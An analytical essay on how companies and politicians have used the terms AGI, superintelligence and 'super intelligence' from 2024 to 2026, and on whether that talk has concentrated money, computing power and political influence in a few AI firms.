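Nvidia makes most of the chips that companies use to train AI, so Jensen Huang has an interest in persuading people that more computing power is worth buying. He first declared that AGI had arrived on a podcast in March 2026, after accepting the host's test of whether AI could build a billion-dollar company. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he pointed to the success of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and imagined agents designing online influencers or running digital communities.

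On an earnings call in August, Huang instead called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks. What mattered, he told investors, was that AI had become productive and its output was profitable, so customers who bought more computing power would make more money.

Eleven days later, on 6 September, Huang again declared that AGI had arrived, prompted by OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 would soon be running.

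In March and again in September, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived. It can't have arrived both times, and the second declaration didn't correct the first, because the first rested on what an AI agent might earn and the second on a particular model, Astra. His sales pitch stayed the same throughout: Nvidia's customers should buy more chips whether AGI has arrived or is a senseless goal. TechSpot and TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* both concluded that he seemed to be selling hardware. He could still be right about Astra, but judging that requires examining the model.

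OpenAI was more careful than Huang. At a briefing before Astra's release on 3 September, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

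It isn't clear which definition he meant. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes the charter's words about economically valuable work alongside the announcement, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. The charter's definition is easier to check, and Astra seems to fall well short of it, since it produced acceptable work on only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Someone using the looser definition could cite Astra's near-perfect results on ARC Prize's games and conclude that it is AGI.

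Siegler thinks Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term and saw no downside to it. Six months earlier, OpenAI would have risked a public rejection, because a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel of experts. The panel was gone by September, and no regulator replaced it. Constantin points out that the American government's review of Astra before its release was voluntary and expressly not an approval, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

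However, the absence of the clause also counts in Brockman's favour. He had a contractual reason to call a model AGI before April 2026 but none in September, so he wasn't saying it to escape payments to Microsoft.

### "Superintelligence" and "powerful AI"

A few days before the launch, Brockman's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and then an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, a post on a personal blog (Hermes, 2026). Altman had already called the term sloppy in early 2025 and told the broadcaster CNBC that August that it was "not a super useful term".

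Despite his doubts, Altman raised OpenAI's goal from AGI to superintelligence. In a January 2025 post, he wrote that the company knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. By June he was calling OpenAI "a superintelligence research company". Other companies made the same move that year. Mark Zuckerberg had announced in January 2024 that Meta's goal was general intelligence. In the summer of 2025 he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them achieve their own goals. Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November 2025, within weeks of gaining the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

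Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" because, he wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*, "AGI" is imprecise and has picked up "sci-fi baggage and hype". He uses the term to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work by itself on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once.

Critics can reasonably see the shift to "superintelligence" as a way for companies to keep promising more than their products can do. As chatbots matched people on more and more tests, "human-level" sounded less impressive to investors and to the researchers Meta was trying to hire with enormous pay packages, while "superintelligence" still described something no product had achieved. Belsunces Gonçalves's account of deep hype predicts this kind of change.

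A believer has an equally simple explanation: people who think they are close to a goal start planning for the next one. Both explanations predict much the same vocabulary, so a more useful question is whether a new term makes a company's claims easier or harder to check. Amodei's description makes them easier to check, because a reader can ask whether any model yet works unaided for weeks at the standard of a leading scientist. Zuckerberg's is so broad that it makes checking harder, since even simple software, such as a calendar that reminds people to exercise, already helps them achieve their goals.

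### Stargate and the "Manhattan Project" for AGI

Politicians adopted the label while the companies were moving away from it. President Trump announced the Stargate project at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after he took office, with Altman, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle beside him. The companies planned to spend $100 billion immediately and $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. Investors were to provide the money, but Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help with electricity supplies. Elon Musk, then a close adviser to Trump and already suing OpenAI, wrote that the partners didn't have the money.

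Son and Altman both talked about AGI at the launch, but it was one of several attractions. Ellison talked about cancer vaccines. In its announcement, OpenAI promised American leadership in AI, hundreds of thousands of jobs and a contribution to national security, and mentioned AGI only towards the end. A president might well have welcomed a car manufacturer that promised as many jobs, so the launch is weak evidence that the AGI story in particular won his support. The project also produced computing capacity that OpenAI has used. Fried reports that the company trained Astra at the Stargate site in Texas.

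In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on relations with China, put AGI at the top of its recommendations. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Five months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted such a government project in his widely read essay *Situational Awareness*.

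Narayanan and Kapoor object that AGI, unlike the atomic bomb, has no unmistakable moment of success. Eric Schmidt, who is far more impressed by AGI than they are, objected on strategic grounds in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang in March 2025. They argued that China would probably respond to a Manhattan Project for AGI with threats or sabotage, much as a country might attack a rival's nuclear facilities before they were finished. The original Manhattan Project also depended on secrecy, but nobody can hide data centres that use as much electricity as a city.

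Congress did not create the programme, but the comparison remained in use. In November 2025 Trump signed an order establishing the Genesis Mission, which uses federal AI infrastructure to speed up research in fields such as biotechnology and quantum science. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) describes it as an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Its purpose is scientific discovery with AI, which a government could pursue without expecting AGI, so the comparison evidently does not depend on the AGI label.

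### Whether China is racing to AGI

The Genesis order places the United States in a "decisive race" for AI, according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. Jacob Helberg, a member of the congressional commission who also advised the head of the defence software company Palantir, made the more specific claim to Reuters in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI. That is true only if China is competing for AGI in particular, not just for better AI.

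Some Chinese companies are clearly pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as his company's goal. Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's first priority, and later set artificial superintelligence as the ultimate aim. Executives in Hangzhou have the same reasons to impress investors as executives in San Francisco, but their statements are equally good evidence of their companies' goals.

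The evidence about the Chinese government is more mixed. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to developing 通用人工智能. This is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a category that includes any chatbot. The same sentence can therefore read as a bid for AGI or as ordinary industrial policy, depending on the translation.

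The Chinese government's later plans concentrated on using AI. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aimed for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, across areas including factories, research, health care and public administration. AGI isn't among its targets. China could be running a secret AGI programme, and heavy investment in chips and data centres would serve either that or wider use of AI. But the public record up to the end of 2025 gave much stronger support to the claim that China wanted to lead in AI than to the claim that its government had begun a crash programme for AGI.

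A country that falls behind in equipping its hospitals with AI can catch up later, as countries have with electricity. The argument that caution is reckless requires a race whose loser can never recover, and a race to AGI fits that description, especially if the winner could use AGI to build better AI. American officials who cite China's progress in ordinary AI as proof of a race to AGI are therefore claiming an urgency that their evidence doesn't support. They may also help start such a race, since a Chinese official who reads that Washington wants a Manhattan Project for AGI has a reason to ask for one too.

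### Trump's "super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI should be called "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between that name and "superior intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). More than 50,000 people voted, and 65 percent chose "super". His order telling US agencies to use the name cites no other consultation.

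He signed it on 29 September under the title *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. Federal agencies must now use "super intelligence", or SI, in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording. Six technology leaders, including Brockman, Amodei and Huang, also signed the copy that Trump posted.

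The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that “super intelligence” now officially covers whatever federal law already calls AI, which is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That includes a program that forecasts how many beds a hospital will need next week. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

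Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objected that "super intelligence" already describes hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Wiley is more concerned that federal terms may no longer match those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes.

The name may have appealed to the White House for political reasons. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House unveiled an accord with the industry on the same day, and that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies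 instead of regulating them. A few days earlier, Kratsios had told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid creating international bodies that might constrain innovation.

This fits the claim that AGI is a story that justifies concentrating power, since officials gave the technology a more flattering name while promising its makers light regulation. But Trump had resisted calls for more oversight before he went to the UN, so the new name can't have caused that policy, though it may have helped win support for it.

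### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders used nearly the same word for the opposite purpose. When he first proposed a ban on superintelligence on 3 September, he objected to letting a few "Big Tech oligarchs" decide what happens to humanity (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September, the day after Trump's speech at the UN.

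The bill summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The bill would ban developing or deploying such a system and pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

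Most researchers use "AGI" for a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, so the word "match" means the bill would ban AGI under another name. It might even ban models that people already use. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* that current models have general intelligence, and if they are right, the bill's first definition would seem to cover those models. Brockman's "I think we're there" could be used to argue that it covers OpenAI's. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this complaint from a libertarian position, and argues that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would prohibit.

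Sanders and Casar could answer that a ban has to begin below the danger level, because waiting until a machine surpasses humanity would be unsafe. That is a fair argument for the pause, but a less convincing reason to threaten people with prison under a definition that experts can't agree how to apply. The second definition, about disempowering humanity, is better in one respect, because it specifies a dangerous ability and doesn't depend on what counts as general intelligence. Testing for that ability would be hard, though regulators could test for parts of it, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks.

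Gary Marcus has spent years disputing claims that AGI is close. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban that only one country observes.

Some people in the industry supported the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, but it shows that fear of superintelligence can lead to attempts to take power away from AI companies. Critics who regard superintelligence as the companies' own propaganda need to explain this.

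### What the public hears

In September 2026, the government was using "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, while two lawmakers wanted to ban "superintelligence". A court would apply the definition in the bill, but a voter who combined the two uses would wrongly conclude that Sanders wanted to ban all AI, including spam filters.

Cappelletti's story for the Associated Press described the banned systems as ones that exceed human cognitive ability, leaving out those that only match it. On X, Sanders promoted the bill as an immediate pause on advanced development, and his post had about 111,000 views when Marcus reproduced it. Another user, Andrew Curran, quoted the "match or exceed" test and the prison sentence in a post that had 309,000 views. Readers of the two posts could have formed very different ideas of what Sanders was proposing.

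Pollsters usually avoid the problem by describing the technology in their questions. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 63 percent of American adults supported banning AI that is smarter than humans. This is useful evidence of what people think about such machines, but not of what they picture when an executive on the news announces "AGI" without explaining it. To find that out, a pollster would have to ask people to define the term in their own words. Trump's vote on Truth Social was even less informative, because his followers could only choose between two flattering names, neither of which was "artificial intelligence."

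## Whether talk of AGI has concentrated power

A few companies and their founders have gained a great deal of money and control since ChatGPT appeared, and many of them talk about AGI, but that doesn't show that the talk brought them the money. To find out, we would have to see how the same companies would have done if they had built the same products but promised only useful software. Nobody can observe that, so the best evidence comes from cases where a company talked about AGI without having the products, or had the products without talking about AGI, and from the reasons officials gave for their decisions.

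### Computing power, money and votes

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022. These figures are approximate because the data miss some owners.

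All five were very large companies long before ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic, which talk about advanced AI much more than Oracle does, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud providers, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, Anthropic about 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence laboratory 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought most AI computing power probably wasn't going to the leading developers.

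Investors' money is more concentrated. AI companies received $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion that venture capitalists put into American companies in the first half of 2026, SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60 percent of the money committed to American startups, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). PitchBook (2026) calculated that without the five largest deals, the first quarter's total would fall by 73.2 percent, from $267.2 billion to about $72 billion.

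Companies then raised even larger sums on the stock market. SpaceX, which had bought Musk's AI company xAI, raised about $75 billion in June. In November Anthropic broke that record by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. Anthropic has also committed to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At the end of the first day of trading, investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

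The people who bought those shares got almost no control. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds a single "Class F" share. That share carries no claim on profits but has 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Amazon and Google hold shares with no votes. At SpaceX, Musk has 85.1 percent of the voting power (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026).

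Founders can get such terms without talking about AGI. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. So did 41 percent of all companies that went public that year, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

Anthropic's more unusual feature is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. Anthropic justifies the trust by saying that advanced AI is important and dangerous. Talk of powerful AI therefore explains the limit on the founders' power better than the power itself. The limit may be weak, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

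The ability to make a good model has spread much further than the money. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A company that dislikes OpenAI's prices or terms can switch to a slightly less capable open-weight model and run it itself. Axios reported in July that American companies' sudden interest in doing this was threatening the returns investors expected.

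But Raschka's comparison covers only models that the public can use, and the leading companies keep stronger ones to themselves. Anyone who downloads a large open-weight model also needs computers to run it, and may rent them from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Open-weight models therefore weaken OpenAI and Anthropic more than they weaken the owners of the data centres.

### Raising capital

If talk attracts money by itself, companies should gain from talking about AI even when they don't act on what they say. In *AI Washing*, Li tested this with data on 721 American companies from 2016 to 2024. Li measured talk by the plans for in-house AI that executives described to investors on earnings calls, and action by the number of employees whose résumés showed AI expertise. When Li compared each company with its own past, more talk did not predict more AI staff.

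Investors rewarded companies for talking about AI, but only briefly. An increase of one standard deviation in AI talk raised a company's share price by about 0.2 percent over three days, but within a year the gain had turned into a loss of 1.9 percent. An increase of one standard deviation in AI staff had no immediate effect on the share price, but was associated with a gain of 9.3 percent over twelve months.

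Li found that executives of companies selling new shares talked much more about AI in the week around the sale, though the companies did not hire more AI staff. Investors rewarded this talk about seven times as much as usual. If the usual reward is 0.2 percent, that is about 1.4 percent, or $14 million on a sale of $1 billion. The company keeps that money even if its share price later falls.

This is the best evidence that talk helps companies raise capital, but the effect is small. 1.4 percent of Anthropic's $81 billion would be only about $1.1 billion. Li excluded technology companies and studied talk about AI in general, so the effect of AGI talk on a company like OpenAI could be much larger or smaller.

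*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) found a similar pattern among listed Chinese companies. Those that exaggerated their AI work gained in the three to six months after their claims and lost over the following half year. Pension funds and other long-term investors often spotted the exaggeration by visiting the companies. A fund manager can check whether a manufacturer employs AI engineers, but can't inspect an AGI that nobody has built, so investors may believe promises about AGI for longer.

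Investments in private companies suggest that a promise can be worth far more than 1.4 percent. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that learns without data from people. Huxiu's *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026), a Forbes article on a Chinese business site, describes a pitch without slides in which Silver said that even toasters could have AI. The investors at that meeting were not convinced, but Silver still raised $1.1 billion at a reported valuation of $5.1 billion, with no product and no revenue. About a month earlier, the venture capital firm Sequoia and others had invested $11 million at a valuation of about $55 million. Excluding the $1.1 billion, the company's value rose about 73-fold in a few weeks, and Sequoia invested again at the higher price.

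Silver's reputation may explain the investment as well as the promise does. Huxiu's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026) counted nine AI companies that had reached billion-dollar valuations within six months of their founding that year, nearly all without a product. It concluded that investors were paying for the founders' track records. *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017) supports this with an experiment that randomly varied what emails told nearly 4,500 investors about startups. Information about the founders made investors more interested, while information about the company's progress made little difference.

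A simpler explanation for Anthropic's success is that customers are buying its product. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, investors were paying about 22 times annualized sales. If revenue grew by 45 percent a quarter for one more year, that price would be about five times annualized sales. An investor could therefore have bought the shares on the sales figures alone, without any opinion about AGI.

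Such growth rarely lasts, however, so an investor who expects it to continue needs a reason. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, which is very close to what believers in AGI expect. He also finds that Anthropic tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Companies have to disclose risks, so the number of pages is poor evidence that describing them is a sales technique.

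SpaceX's offering shows that a company can make an enormous promise without AGI. It told investors that it could compete for markets worth $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion in AI. Nearly all of the AI figure came from business applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Yet Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that the part of SpaceX containing xAI and the social network X took in only $818 million in the first quarter. Satellite internet brought in $11.4 billion of the company's $18.7 billion in revenue the previous year, according to Oman Observer. If promising useful software can support that much optimism, leaving AGI out of the sales pitch might reduce investment less than critics suppose.

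### Permits and public money for data centres

The AI Now Institute argues that companies use the promise of AGI and the fear of China to win public support for infrastructure that strengthens their hold on the market. The critics' best example is Stargate, but its backers promised jobs and medical advances as well as AGI, so we can't tell from the launch which promise mattered.

Official documents seldom cite AGI as a reason for policies that favour data centres. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* justifies this by national security, prosperity and scientific leadership, without mentioning AGI. Virginia's legislature had already approved a sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment in 2008, when almost nobody outside AI research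 had heard the term AGI. Wanting investment in their district is reason enough for politicians to approve a data centre, whatever its owner plans to do with it.

Talk of AGI could still matter indirectly by making companies want more and larger data centres. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. A company that expected only better office software might have asked for less, and officials who never think about AGI would then have approved fewer sites. But about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to running its models for users, and it would have needed that half even if nobody there believed in AGI.

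Voters have been much harder to persuade than officials. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 they decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

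The results are strong evidence against the idea that the AGI story has made the public willing to accept any burden. They are weaker evidence about data centres in general, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Also, a developer that loses in one town may build in the next.

### Regulation and lobbying

OpenAI has used AGI to argue for lighter regulation. In March 2025 it sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. In the cover letter, OpenAI said that American AI was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. OpenAI asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures.

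Politicians then tried to give the industry what it wanted. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed an order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. In it he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws he considered too burdensome.

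The White House had heard the AGI argument before it acted, so the argument could have influenced the order. But the order doesn't mention AGI and contains no direct evidence of that influence. It says that the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that companies must be free to innovate. National security is therefore the better-documented explanation. Critics can reply that the race seems urgent partly because people expect it to lead to AGI. Earlier drafts of the order, or messages between officials and companies, could show whether that expectation influenced it.

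Ordinary lobbying also explains a good deal. In 2024 Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, spent about $24 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI spent less than $2 million. More recently, AI investors and executives have put large sums into elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that began with more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Brockman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both expect extremely powerful AI, so this belief can't explain why Brockman and Anthropic funded opposing sides.

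Security arguments that don't rely on AGI can also protect American companies from competition. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). If Congress agreed, some customers would have to return to American models. The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open-weight models, which would limit the benefit to OpenAI and Anthropic.

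States have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

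The AI Now Institute says that companies use grand stories about AGI to "quell any form of interrogation and critique". These laws show that the stories have often failed. The stories may have helped to produce the laws, since legislators were responding to fears of catastrophe that the companies had encouraged. But the penalties are light. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

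### Research on other kinds of AI

The AI Now Institute points out that the largest technology companies control the computing power, data and researchers that bigger models require, and argues that they have therefore steered the whole field towards "bigger is better". *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. About 70 percent of new American PhDs in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21 percent in 2004.

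Those dates count against the idea that AGI talk caused the shift. The shift was nearly complete before ChatGPT appeared, and the AI Now Institute itself dates the companies' push for talent and computing power to around 2012. Bigger models were working better, and only rich companies could afford them. DeepMind and OpenAI recruited some researchers with the promise of AGI, but high salaries and access to computers would have attracted many of them anyway.

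Wen and Guo have the best statistical evidence that talk can harm research. Chinese industries with more exaggerated AI claims later produced fewer high-quality inventions, as measured by patents. Wen and Guo suggest that exaggeration draws money away from real work. The influence may also run the other way, because an industry short of good inventions has more reason to exaggerate. They used statistical methods to deal with such problems, but no method removes them completely. Their result also concerns invention across whole industries, so it doesn't show that AGI talk has drawn researchers away from particular kinds of work, such as small medical models whose decisions can be explained.

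The prospect of AGI has also attracted money to alternatives to large language models. Silver started his billion-dollar company because he thinks the usual way of training AI can't last. Yann LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is working on models of the physical world and planned to do only research in its first year. Few investors would spend so much on unproven research without hope of an enormous return. Talk of AGI may therefore have widened the range of expensive approaches to general intelligence while leaving less money and talent for modest projects with other aims.

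### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also take power from AI companies. Early in 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with military contractors. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

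The courts have disagreed about the designation, which the government made under two different laws. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

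So far the government has prevailed. Anthropic could not get the military to accept two conditions, even though the military wanted its product. The Pentagon could refuse more easily because it could turn to OpenAI. A single dominant AI company could have bargained harder, so spreading power among companies can leave each of them weaker against the state. The designation has not ruined Anthropic, however. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists the dispute among the risks to investors, who bought $81 billion of shares anyway.

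Neither side's argument depended on AGI, though the dispute would matter more if AI were more capable. Anthropic objected to uses of existing models, and the government could have made a similar argument about any supplier able to alter its software after delivery. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, but under the appeals court's reasoning, a developer's influence over its model can itself threaten national security. If governments remove that influence, citizens will have to rely on courts and legislatures to stop officials from misusing the model, whereas if companies keep it, a few unelected executives will help decide what an army can do.

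### If the industry had promised only useful software

Much of the concentration would probably have happened without talk of AGI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already dominated cloud computing, and training costs favour companies with many customers, as Korinek and Vipra explain. Founders were already using special shares to keep control of their companies, and states were competing for data centres. SiliconANGLE reports that PitchBook attributes AI's share of venture funding to cheaper software development and to models that startups can build on, neither of which depends on a belief in AGI.

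The AGI story seems to have mattered more in the early years, before OpenAI and Anthropic had much to sell. OpenAI had no commercial product when Microsoft invested in 2019, and the two companies took AGI seriously enough to write it into their contract. An investor who expected only a better chatbot would have had little reason to pay for years of research. The same companies might have become leaders without the story, but probably later and with less money. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that deep hype also nudges policy and reinforces private control, but the promoters' public statements can't show how much money or influence the companies would have had without it.

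A better study would separate news about what AI can do from talk about what it will become. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) shows how to do the first part. It uses the release of a new version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in September 2025 as a dividing line, and compares companies with different degrees of exposure to AI. Companies that were one standard deviation more exposed went on to have capital spending about 9.6 percent higher, for a given level of spending the year before. Researchers could apply the same method to days on which an executive predicted AGI but released nothing:

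effect of AGI talk = (change after an AGI prediction) − (change over the same days at similar companies that made none)

The change could be in a company's share price, borrowing costs or the money it raised. If talk of AGI mattered, the result should be well above zero even when the company had no new product. Executives may choose to speak just before good news, so the researchers would also have to check what the company announced in the following weeks.

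Experiments could avoid that problem. Researchers could show venture capitalists pitches with the same founders and sales figures, changing only whether the company promised AGI or useful software. They could also show town councillors a proposal for a data centre, changing only whether its owner planned to build AGI or store photographs. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws have already shown that this kind of test can work on real investors.

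But any experiment run now would probably understate the effect of the story. Investors have heard about AGI for years, and many would think of it even when reading a pitch that promised only useful software.
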